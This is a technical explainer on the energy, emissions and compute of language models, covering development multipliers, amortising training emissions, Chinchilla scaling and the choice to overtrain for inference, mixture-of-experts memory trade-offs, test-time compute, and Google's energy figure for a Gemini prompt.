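The logs also help explain the gap between Moshi and other models. The final run took 15.5% of the compute for the ordinary text model inside Moshi, while the main training took 3.9% of the compute for the new speech model. Developers of text models can draw on years of published results and test ideas on small versions, whereas Kyutai had to run more of its experiments at full size. It was also a new lab with no earlier projects to build on. An established lab may have done some of the work for a new model in an earlier project, which an account of the new model will leave out.

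| Project | GPU-hours | Share used by final runs | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 3.46 million | 31% | 3.2 |
| OLMo (2025 account) | 1.65 million | 59% | 1.7 |
| Olmo 3, without synthetic data | 8.34 million | 18% | 5.6 |
| Moshi | over 3 million | under 4% | over 25 |

Moshi's development used about 5 GWh and caused 319 tonnes of emissions. It used 40% as much electricity as Olmo 3's but caused less than 8% of the emissions, because Kyutai trained in France. It consumed more water than Olmo 3's, at 19 million litres, because nuclear and hydroelectric power consume a lot of water. López-Rauhut and colleagues had no power readings, so they assumed that the chips ran at 95% of their rated power throughout. They acknowledge that this may be too high for debugging and early experiments.

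### What open-weight releases disclose

Companies that release a model's parameters often publish its training time and the type of chip, and some add energy or emissions. *LLaMA* calculates both from its GPU-hours, using the US average carbon intensity. Later Llama reports use the same kind of estimate, and Morrison and colleagues note that all three generations assume that chips run at full power. They also note that the Llama 2 report doesn't state its carbon intensity and that the Llama 3 report uses a regional one. The models' published emissions are therefore hard to compare, though a reader can redo the calculation from the GPU-hours.

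Other developers report less detail. For its Gemma models, Google published one emissions total for pretraining, but not the electricity used, the carbon intensity or a figure for each model. Morrison's group found no public figures for the resources used to train Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Mistral, a French developer, commissioned a wider life cycle analysis, but it combines training and inference in one figure, as Willison (2025) complained.

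Most of these reports cover only the final runs. *LLaMA* is an exception, estimating that the whole development period of roughly five months used about 2,638 MWh and emitted about 1,015 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. None of the Llama or Gemma reports covers water or hardware manufacture. Outsiders can't use a standard multiplier to account for the missing experiments, because known multipliers range from 1.7 to more than 25. Morrison and colleagues ask developers to publish at least their own multiplier. EU law requires some documentation of compute and energy, but mainly for regulators.

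Development also continues after release, as other people fine-tune, compress and merge open models. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) points out that hardly anyone measures or discloses the energy this takes. For the largest closed models, only outside estimates are available even for the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 310 GWh, about 25 times the electricity used for the whole Olmo 3 project.

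### Spreading training emissions over use

A developer trains a model once and may then use it billions of times. To include training in the footprint of one answer, an analyst divides the total training emissions by the number of answers the model will produce in its lifetime. This is amortisation, the method by which companies spread the cost of a machine over its years of use. In the formula of Fernandez and colleagues, the footprint of an answer has three parts:

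- the emissions from producing that answer
- a share of the hardware's embodied emissions, in proportion to the time the answer occupies the hardware
- the emissions from experiments and training, divided by the number of answers over the model's lifetime

*Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, which Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues at Amazon published in July 2026, shows that the result depends on three choices. One is which training emissions to count. An analyst can count only the final run or the whole project, and only the chips or also idle servers and manufacturing. The group suggests that developers start with what they can report now: full-system power for the final run, a public estimate for the hardware and the average carbon intensity of the local grid. They could add experiments once they have the data.

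Another choice is the functional unit. Developers already count requests, but a long conversation can take many times as much computation as a one-word classification. Token counts track computation more closely, although they don't suit images or sound. Seconds of chip time track it best, but they mean little to users and are harder to forecast.

The remaining choice is what lifetime to assume for the model, since nobody knows it in advance. Among the retired models in the Amazon paper, Claude 2 lasted about 13 months and GPT-4 about 25. The researchers recommend that the developer start with a cautious estimate, revise it as usage data come in, and correct it when the model is retired.

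Suppose a company runs the Olmo 3 models as a service that produces 10 million answers in the first month, and traffic grows by 10% a month. The service will have produced about 245 million answers if the company retires the models after 13 months, and about 983 million if it retires them after 25 months.

| Training emissions counted | Per answer, 13 months | Per answer, 25 months |
|---|---|---|
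| Final runs only (647 tonnes) | 2.6 g | 0.7 g |
| Whole project (4,251 tonnes) | 17.3 g | 4.3 g |

Both lifetimes are within the range that the Amazon researchers observed, but the shorter one quadruples the grams attributed to each answer. With constant traffic it would roughly double them, so the growth forecast matters as much as the retirement date. Changing the boundary as well gives a range of 0.7 to 17.3 grams per answer for the same models and service.

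Bashir and colleagues conclude that two honest reports on one model can differ by more than a factor of 100. They multiply a factor of 5 for the boundary by 6–25 for the functional unit and 2 for the lifetime, which gives 60 to 250. The functional-unit factor overstates the disagreement, because the choice of unit mostly changes how an analyst divides emissions between short and long requests and leaves the average per request the same. Some of their inputs also need correcting. They give the final run's share for OLMo as 50%, but it was 59% of GPU-hours and about two-thirds of the emissions from electricity.

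Their calculation of when training matters is more useful. For a large model whose final run used 45,000 MWh, training accounts for 94% of the emissions per request at 10 million requests a day, but only 6% at 2.5 billion. Counting experiments as well as the final run raises these shares to 99% and 25%. Leaving out training therefore understates emissions per request far more for models with few users than for the most popular services.

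How the model is run also affects the comparison. Morrison and colleagues simulated a chat service on one H100 chip. When requests arrived once a second, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had to answer about a billion before inference caused as many emissions as its final training run. When all the requests arrived together and the chip could process them in large batches, it took 21 billion requests. The BLOOM team ran a much less busy service, with about 558 requests an hour on 16 chips. Each request used about 4 watt-hours, and roughly three-quarters of the electricity went on keeping the model in memory.

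Nobody knows how many answers an open model has produced, even in retrospect, because anyone can download and run it. Who should report the training emissions is also unclear. If every company that uses Llama 3 reports them in full, the same emissions are counted thousands of times, but if each company leaves them to another, nobody reports them. Bashir and colleagues describe several possible rules, such as making only the original developer report them, but the industry hasn't agreed on one.

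Fernandez and colleagues argue for assessing a model's full life cycle even when one stage dominates. They accept that adding up the emissions from inference may be enough for the largest services, and that experiments and training account for most of the impact of research models. But they say the initial impact is still substantial, since a model has to serve billions of requests before inference overtakes training, and that new applications such as multi-agent systems may add further stages. Where companies keep the necessary data secret, they suggest that analysts use averages and secondary sources in the meantime. Data on hardware are improving too. Morrison, Smith and Strubell wrote in 2026 that chip makers disclose nothing about manufacturing impacts, but Fernandez's group cites figures that NVIDIA published in 2025.

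For a customer choosing between two finished models, the emissions from running each one are a better guide to the effect of the choice than the amortised figure, because the emissions from training can't be undone. A developer deciding whether to train a replacement can still avoid the emissions from training it, so the amortised figure suits that decision better. Fernandez and colleagues suggest using life cycle assessment to compare full retraining with ways of keeping an existing model useful for longer, such as training it further on new data or letting it look up current information.

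## From Chinchilla to smaller models trained for longer

A developer has to choose a language model's size before training it, usually with a set number of chips for a set time. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed amount of compute, doubling the number of parameters halves the amount of text the model can learn from. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked out which combination of model size and amount of text gives the best model for a given amount of training compute. Their method is still the usual starting point, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use therefore train smaller models on much more text.

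### The Chinchilla experiment

Before 2022, most developers used extra compute to train larger models. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

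In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested this advice by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They judged each model by its loss, a measure of prediction error that is lower when the model gives the correct next token in a text a higher probability.

They estimated the best size in three ways. In one, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets, tried many sizes within each and found the size with the lowest loss. Lastly, they fitted a formula to all the results:

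L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (P in the earlier formulas) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text exactly. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

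For a fixed compute budget of 6·N·D, the loss is lowest where α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. At that point, the benefit of a slightly larger model is cancelled by the harm of training it on correspondingly less data. If α and β are about equal, the best model size and the best amount of data both grow with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute increases each by a factor of about 3.2. All three methods gave roughly this result. The first method gave 20 billion tokens as the best amount of data for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205 billion tokens for one with 10 billion, which became the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

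Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan's group to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and normally falls during a run. Kaplan's group used one learning-rate schedule for all models and took the results of shorter runs from partway through longer ones, when the rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they should have.

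DeepMind then tested the recipe at full scale. Its researchers estimated that Gopher was about four times too large for the compute used to train it, so they used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. It also needs about a quarter as much compute per token as Gopher to run.

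Some of the improvement may have come from Chinchilla's better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and its slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. The researchers had only these two comparable runs at large scale. All their runs used less than one full pass through the data, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a developer runs out of text and has to repeat it.

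### Correcting the constants

The formula is more useful for planning than the 20-token rule because it predicts the loss for any combination of model size and data. But the constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. They implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the cause. They recovered 240 of the original results from a chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and the loss from the point's colour. Fitting the formula again gave

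L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

which implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, as Hoffmann's group confirmed. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stop explains why the 2022 paper gave such narrow error ranges, which would have required some 600,000 training runs.

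According to the corrected formula, Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its penalties were 0.050 for limited size and 0.132 for limited data, or 0.182 in total. Chinchilla's were 0.081 and 0.075, or about 0.157 in total.

The replication therefore supported the recipe but corrected the formula. The formula's constants are still uncertain, and the standard error of B is more than 60% of its value. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the text, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite a later study in which the ratio was lower for better data. Other formulas may predict better. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), a newer formula had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting the loss of larger models, and less than half when predicting the effect of more data.

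### Adding the cost of use

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-token rule only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. Inference takes about 2·N operations per token for a model with N parameters, so each extra parameter adds to the compute needed for every answer. This matters most for heavily used models.

In *LLaMA*, Meta's researchers gave this as their reason for departing from the Chinchilla recipe. They argued that among models of equal quality, the best is the one that runs fastest, even if a larger one would be cheaper to train. The Chinchilla rule would stop training a 10-billion-parameter model at 200 billion tokens, but they found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. Their 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters, and it could run on a single V100, an older NVIDIA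 chip. They applied the argument mainly to the small models, and trained the largest, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is close to the Chinchilla ratio.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the argument into a calculation. They fixed the loss that the finished model must reach and looked for the size and amount of training data that minimise

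6·N·D_train + 2·N·D_served

where D_served is the number of tokens the model will read and write for users during its lifetime. No simple formula gives the answer, so they solved it numerically. When the model will serve far fewer tokens than it was trained on, the answer is close to the Chinchilla recipe. As use grows, the best model becomes smaller and needs longer training.

In one example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Using the constants from the 2022 Chinchilla paper, they calculated that training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data would cut total compute by 17%. With the corrected constants, the saving is about 28%, because the larger model would be trained on only 260 billion tokens and inference would make up more of its total compute.

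### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla with a model half its size. With the corrected constants, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

Halving the parameters to 35 billion raises the size penalty to 0.1037. To keep the same loss, the data penalty has to fall to 0.0530, which takes about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model then costs 7.66·10^23 FLOP instead of 5.88·10^23, or 30% more. But each served token takes 70 billion fewer operations, so the smaller model repays the extra training after

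1.78·10^23 / (7·10^10) ≈ 2.5 trillion served tokens.

The same calculation works for other sizes. All the models in this table have the same predicted loss.

| Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (10^23 FLOP) | Extra training repaid after (trillion served tokens) | Training plus 10 trillion served tokens (10^23 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.4 | 5.9 | – | 19.9 |
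| 50 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| 35 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 14.7 |
| 25 | 7.8 | 11.7 | 6.5 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 16.2 | 19.5 | 13.6 | 23.5 |

For 10 trillion served tokens, the 35-billion-parameter model uses close to the least compute, 26% less than the 70-billion-parameter one. Making the model smaller still soon increases the compute needed. Below about 11 billion parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds Chinchilla's two penalties combined, so by this formula no amount of training text would let the model match Chinchilla.

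Counting operations probably makes the break-even point look too distant. A model writes its output one token at a time, which leaves the chip waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues assume 50% utilisation for training and for reading a request, but only 1% for writing the answer. With their average request of 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens, the break-even point of 2.5 trillion tokens is equivalent to 8.9 billion requests. Measured in chip time, it falls to about 235 million requests. A busy service that processes many requests together would achieve more than 1% utilisation, so its break-even point would lie between these two figures.

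The result is also sensitive to the constants. With Hoffmann's unrounded values, the 35-billion-parameter model needs only 2.57 trillion training tokens. It then takes less compute to train than Chinchilla, so its total compute is lower from the first token served. Those values fit the data worse, so 2.5 trillion served tokens is the better estimate of the break-even point. But the calculation depends on closing a gap of 0.022 in the loss, and the replication's readings of the loss of each original run are accurate only to within about 0.01.

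Another problem is that the smaller model gets 104 tokens per parameter, about the limit of what Hoffmann's group tested. To see what happens beyond that, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving, although only the smallest went beyond 1,000. However, formulas fitted to the shorter runs overestimated how much the extra data would help. The smaller models in the table would therefore probably need more training text than the table lists, and would have to be used for longer to make up for their extra training.

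### How far developers go

Meta trained its smallest Llama model on about 150 tokens per parameter in the first generation and 290 in the second, and it trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 1,900. The European Commission's guidelines give token counts for six unnamed small language models, with ratios from about 870 to 60,000 tokens per parameter. The model with the highest ratio has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The smallest model listed in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also has 0.6 billion parameters. Another of the six, with 2.6 billion parameters, was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times.

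The 0.6-billion-parameter model took 1.3·10^23 FLOP to train. A developer following the 20-token rule would have used that compute to train a model with about 33 billion parameters. Extrapolating the corrected formula this far is risky, but it suggests that a 3.5-billion-parameter model could have reached the same loss with about an eightieth of the training compute. The 0.6-billion-parameter model would have to serve about 22 trillion tokens before the compute it saved at inference made up for its extra training compute.

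A developer might still prefer the smaller model because it needs less memory. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, it takes 1.2 GB, compared with 7 GB for the larger one, so it fits on many more devices. Neither the Chinchilla rule nor the objective of Sardana's group includes a memory limit.

### Mixture-of-experts models and memory

The developer of a mixture-of-experts model has to choose both the number of active parameters, which determines the compute per token, and the total number, which determines the memory. Thinking Machines' open model Inkling has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to Willison (2026) in *Inkling*. That is about 1,100 tokens per active parameter but only 46 per total parameter, so it is unclear how the 20-token rule applies.

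Researchers have fitted new formulas for these models. A team from Tencent and the University of Macau ran 446 experiments for *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) and found that the best share of active parameters shrinks as the total number of parameters grows. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports a similar pattern at five compute budgets. Using a smaller share of the parameters for each token raised the best total size, lowered the best active size and reduced the achievable loss. A developer who considered only the number of operations would therefore keep adding experts that most tokens don't use.

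Those idle experts still take up memory. *A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) calculates that 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each need 140 GB, which requires two 80 GB A100 chips or six consumer graphics cards with 24 GB each. The model also needs memory for the conversations it is processing. Because each chip has a fixed amount of memory, a model slightly too large for one chip needs a second.

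OpenAI designed its open gpt-oss models with these limits in mind. The larger one has 116.8 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take up about 234 GB and need three 80 GB chips. OpenAI reduced this by quantisation, which means storing parameters in fewer bits. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the parameters in the experts, which make up more than 90% of the total, are stored in 4.25 bits each. This reduces the model to about 65 GB, so it fits on one 80 GB chip. The smaller model, with 20.9 billion parameters and 3.6 billion active, can run on systems with 16 GB of memory.

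*GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) compares the mixture-of-experts model GPT-OSS-20B with two dense models, Qwen3-32B and Yi-34B, which use all their parameters for every token. On one H100, GPT-OSS-20B produced tokens faster, used less energy per thousand tokens and needed much less memory than either dense model, but it took longer to produce its first token. The dense models also have at least 50% more parameters, so the mixture-of-experts design doesn't account for the whole difference in memory.

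When memory is the tightest limit, idle experts become less attractive. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) covers models that can run the same layers more than once, which adds computation without adding stored parameters. At a fixed training budget and a memory limit of 3 GB, the predicted best design had 1.0 billion active parameters and eight experts, and ran its layers twice. With 10 GB, it had 1.6 billion active parameters and 16 experts, and ran its layers once. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) recommends using as many parameters as memory allows, keeping the number of experts low and activating as many of them per token as the inference budget permits.

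Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in 2026, is a model for home computers. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* describes it as a dense model with 30 billion parameters. According to Verdict, Meta says it runs on a Mac or PC with a single consumer graphics card. At about 4 bits per parameter, it would take roughly 16 GB of memory, which leaves some room on a 24 GB card. It does about eight times as much computation per token as the smaller gpt-oss model, but this matters less for a single user, who rarely keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. According to Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta distilled the model from Muse Spark, meaning that it learned from Muse Spark's outputs. The Chinchilla formula doesn't cover distillation, and a count of Muse Glimmer's own training compute leaves out the compute used for Muse Spark.

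### Test-time compute

Developers can also improve answers by using more computation on each one, known as test-time compute, for instance by letting the model reason at length or try several times. This makes the computation needed to run a model matter more. A request of 285 tokens is short for a reasoning model, which may write 10,000 tokens before it answers. At that length, the 35-billion-parameter model in the example above would need about 250 million answers, instead of 8.9 billion, to save as much computation as its extra training used, even without allowing for low utilisation.

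Repeated attempts change the calculation in another way, because a smaller model can make more attempts for the same compute. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A small model that is right 5% of the time has a 75% chance of being right at least once in 27 attempts. If the same budget allows a larger model only one attempt, that model would have to be right 75% of the time to do as well.

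Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, built this into the choice of size. They added a term for the number of attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

With a compute limit of C_inf per token position across all attempts, a model can make k = C_inf/(2·N) attempts. Reducing N therefore increases the size penalty but reduces the penalty for too few attempts. The researchers also built a second model that predicts pass@k directly and accounts for some questions being harder than others. They fitted both to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, and both fits favoured much smaller models, trained for much longer, than the Chinchilla recipe recommends.

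They then trained new models to test the prediction. On eight tasks, with equal budgets for training and inference, the best small model always beat the best conventionally sized one. On simple reasoning questions, a 37-million-parameter model reached 57.9% with about 27 attempts, while a 901-million-parameter model reached 18.4% with one attempt. They had trained the small model on about 115 billion tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter. On other tasks, both results were close to zero, such as 0.14% and 0.07% on one set of school science questions.

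These results may not carry over to commercial models, which are far larger. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so the gain is available only where the correct answer can be identified, for example by a program's tests or a proof checker. Without such a check, as with a legal question, getting 27 different answers does not help a user much. Roberts and colleagues also found that the advantage of small models shrank somewhat after fine-tuning, because long training makes a model harder to adapt.

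Their study covers repeated attempts rather than long reasoning, where the number of tokens per task depends on the model. Sardana's group, by contrast, assumed that models of equal quality serve the same number of tokens. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small averaged 24,000 output tokens per task in one set of tests, while DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 45,000 and GPT-5.4 mini 78,000. A small model that generates three times as many tokens as a larger one loses much of its cost advantage, and a developer can't know how long the model's answers will be until after training.

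### Loss, tasks and unknown demand

All these formulas treat models with equal loss as equally good. Across the 47 models that Sardana's group trained, loss closely tracked the average score on a large set of tests, which is fairly strong evidence for this assumption. Loss was a less reliable guide to scores in individual test categories, where small models often did no better than guessing.

Models of similar size and training can also have different strengths. *LLaMA* compares Meta's 65-billion-parameter model with Chinchilla, which had about the same number of parameters and training tokens. Meta's model did better on most tests of common sense but a few percentage points worse on MMLU, perhaps because its training data included fewer books. Size also seems to matter more for some abilities than for others. Inkling Small has less than a third of the parameters of the original Inkling and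 scored 40 on a general index, compared with the original's 41. It did better on several coding and reasoning tests, but worse on factual knowledge and on agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. A developer who compared the two only by their index scores would miss these differences, as would a customer choosing between finished models.

Demand is also unknown. To use the objective from Sardana's group, developers must estimate before training how many tokens the model will serve, and the group acknowledges that its method assumes they can.

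The developer in the worked example doesn't need a precise forecast of usage, though, because one of the two possible mistakes wastes more compute than the other. If the developer trains the 35-billion-parameter model and nobody uses it, the extra training wastes 1.8·10^23 FLOP. If the developer chooses the 70-billion-parameter model and it serves 10 trillion tokens, the waste is 5.2·10^23 FLOP, nearly three times as much. The 50-billion-parameter model is a cautious compromise, since it takes only 6% more compute to train than the largest and saves that much after serving 0.9 trillion tokens. Much smaller models are riskier. The 20-billion-parameter model takes more than three times as much compute to train as the largest, and choosing it relies on the formula at 800 tokens per parameter, where the formula probably overestimates the value of more text.

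## Google's figure for one Gemini prompt

Developers sizing a model for heavy use and customers choosing between finished models both need to know how much energy an answer takes on a working service, but few companies publish this. In August 2025, Google released the most detailed figure from any operator. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. A 100-watt television uses that much in just under nine seconds. A well-known 2023 estimate for a ChatGPT request was about 3 Wh, but its author had to assume the hardware and the length of the answer.

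### How Google metered the service

Several models answer Gemini's prompts, and supporting models classify, rank and route them. Google's researchers listed all these models and identified the machines that ran each one. A machine has a host tray, which holds ordinary processors and memory, and one or more trays of accelerators. The researchers took power readings for the trays at their power supplies. They also recorded how long each machine was reserved for a model and how much of that time it was idle. The energy for a model is then

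E = Σ P · t · PUE

summed over machines and hours, where P is the power of the host and accelerators together and t is the time reserved for the model. Dividing E by the number of user prompts in the same period, at least a day, gives the average energy per prompt.

| Component | All data centres (Wh) | Share of total | Most efficient 10% of data centres (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 58% | 0.10 |
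| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% | 0.02 |
| Facility overhead | 0.02 | 8% | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.24 | | 0.17 |

The idle machines are mostly spare capacity for traffic peaks and breakdowns, and single-server benchmarks leave them out. The overhead is consistent with Google's average PUE of 1.09, since 0.22 Wh of computing times 1.09 gives 0.24 Wh. The boundary excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside the data centre. It also excludes the network inside the data centre, which the researchers estimate uses negligible energy for a text prompt.

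Mytton stresses in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that the energy figure comes from metering in production, whereas other publications relied on theoretical models or small systems. Outsiders can't check the readings, and Google acknowledges in *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* that nobody has independently verified the estimates.

### Why the narrow count is 0.10 Wh

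For comparison with published benchmarks, the researchers also calculated a narrower figure that counts only the active accelerators. It came to 0.10 Wh, less than the 0.14 Wh that accelerators contribute to the full figure. It is lower because it uses only the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, while the full figure averages over all the data centres that serve Gemini. The researchers chose these sites to imitate a benchmark, which usually keeps its chips busy. A busy chip spreads its power over more prompts, so each prompt uses less energy.

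The full figure is 2.4 times the narrow one for two reasons. Counting the host, idle machines and overhead raises the energy by a factor of about 1.7, and including the less efficient data centres raises it by another factor of 1.4. Elsworth and colleagues mention both reasons but cite the whole factor of 2.4 as evidence that the industry needs a standard measurement boundary. A standard boundary would remove only the factor of 1.7, so two companies that counted the same components could still report different figures because one kept its chips busier.

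### A median of model averages

To find the median, Google's researchers rank the models by average energy per prompt, then count prompts upwards from the model that uses the least energy until they reach half the day's prompts. The published figure is the average for the model where the count stops, not the energy of the middle prompt, because the method gives only an average for each model.

Suppose a light model averages 0.24 Wh and answers 60% of prompts, a larger one averages 1 Wh and answers 30%, and a reasoning model averages 5 Wh and answers 10%. The median by Google's method is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 0.94 Wh, and the reasoning model uses more than half of the energy. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, and these outliers vary widely over time. The median is therefore a poor basis for calculating total energy use,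 although it fairly describes a typical prompt.

The method also affects how to read Google's claim that the median fell 33-fold in a year. The claim implies about 7.9 Wh in May 2024, well above the 2023 estimate for ChatGPT. The researchers attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Among the likely causes they list are:

- mixture-of-experts designs
- arithmetic with fewer bits per number
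- speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the text and the large one checks it
- distillation into smaller models, such as Gemini Flash, which can also process larger batches

The paper doesn't estimate how much each contributed, or name the models that served the median prompt in 2024 and 2025. The median can change sharply when traffic moves between models. Suppose one model uses 8 Wh per prompt and another uses 0.24 Wh. If the smaller model's share of prompts rises from 49% to 51%, the median falls 33-fold while total energy use falls by only 4%. Nothing in the paper suggests that such a shift explains the whole improvement, but some of it may reflect a move to smaller models. Without the mix of models, nobody outside Google can tell how much the average energy use per prompt fell.

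### From a typical prompt to total demand

In November 2026, Garland and Heneghan of Griffith University in Australia estimated how much energy a median can miss. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, they modelled six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, on four plausible designs for a large commercial model. They used the speed of the chips' arithmetic and memory to calculate the time needed to read each request and write the answer, then multiplied that time by the server's power. They added the data centre's overhead and a further 31% for uneven demand, networks and spare capacity.

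| Type of request | Median (Wh) | Mean (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Reasoning | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| Deep problem solving | 2.42 | 5.46 |
| All six types | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Across all requests, the mean energy use is 2.7 times the median, because the most demanding 10% of requests use 58% of the energy. A hundred requests would use about 80 Wh on average, whereas multiplying the median by 100 gives 30 Wh.

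The gap is wider for a whole institution, because one message can set off several model calls when an AI agent searches, plans and uses tools. For a university with 20,000 students, Garland and Heneghan assumed an average of 17.2 million messages a year at 2026 usage. Multiplying these by the median gives 5.1 MWh, but their full model gives 17.3 MWh, 3.4 times as much. In their 2030 scenario, with heavy use of agents, multiplying by the median gives 19 MWh and the full model gives 287 MWh, 15 times as much. Using the mean instead of the median and counting every model call gives 89% of the full model's total in the 2026 case but only 39% in 2030, because agents' calls involve much more text than an ordinary request.

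These numbers depend on an assumed mix of tasks, and the 2026 total has a range of 3 to 47 MWh. The ratio of 2.7 doesn't apply directly to Google's figure, because Garland and Heneghan took the median of individual requests, whereas Google's figure is the average for one model and includes that model's longest answers. If a single model answered every Gemini prompt, Google's median would equal the mean. The gap between them depends on how much traffic goes to models that use more energy, and Google could show its size by publishing the mean as well.

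### Unknown prompts, training and growth

Elsworth and colleagues don't disclose how long the prompts and answers were, so readers can't convert 0.24 Wh into energy per token or work out whether shorter answers contributed to the 33-fold fall. Customers also can't use the figure to compare Gemini with another model on the same question. Measuring real prompts does help Google track its own service, because it doesn't have to guess what people ask or how busy the machines are.

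ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy* criticises the study for leaving out training, which the researchers defer to future work. Training may add little energy per prompt when spread over billions of prompts, but Google hasn't published the figures needed to check. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) points out that the study also leaves out image and video generation.

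The Decoder calls the television comparison "classic PR" because the environmental cost comes from billions of prompts a day, not one. But judging by Google's figure, even billions of ordinary text prompts a day are probably a small part of its energy use. A billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use 88 GWh a year. That is 0.2% of the 44 TWh of energy that Google's parent company, Alphabet, used in 2025, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. If the mean were several times higher than 0.24 Wh, the share would still be only around 1%.

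Google's electricity demand still rose by 37% in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), although its data centres became more efficient that year. Most of that growth must have come from work that the prompt figure doesn't cover, possibly including training, heavier AI requests, video and the computing Google sells to other companies. The prompt figure is therefore of little use in forecasting the company's demand.

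### Market-based and location-based emissions

Google reports emissions of 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent for the median prompt. The figure is so low partly because it is market-based, which means it accounts for the clean power that Google contracts to buy and documents with certificates. A location-based figure would use the average carbon intensity of the local grids. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main standard for corporate emissions, includes both methods.

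Google's electricity in 2024 had an emissions intensity of 94 grams per kWh by the market-based method and 345 by the location-based one. The median prompt's electricity therefore causes 0.023 or 0.083 grams of emissions, respectively. Elsworth and colleagues add 0.010 grams, mainly for manufacturing the hardware, which makes the totals 0.033 and 0.093 grams. Roughly tripling Google's figure makes it comparable with location-based figures.

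The size of this correction varies by region. Alphabet's 2025 emissions from purchased energy were 15.1 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based one. The market-based figure was 93% lower in North America but only 16% lower in the Asia-Pacific region. A prompt answered in Asia therefore has much higher market-based emissions than one answered in the United States, unless the company applies a global average to both, as Google did.

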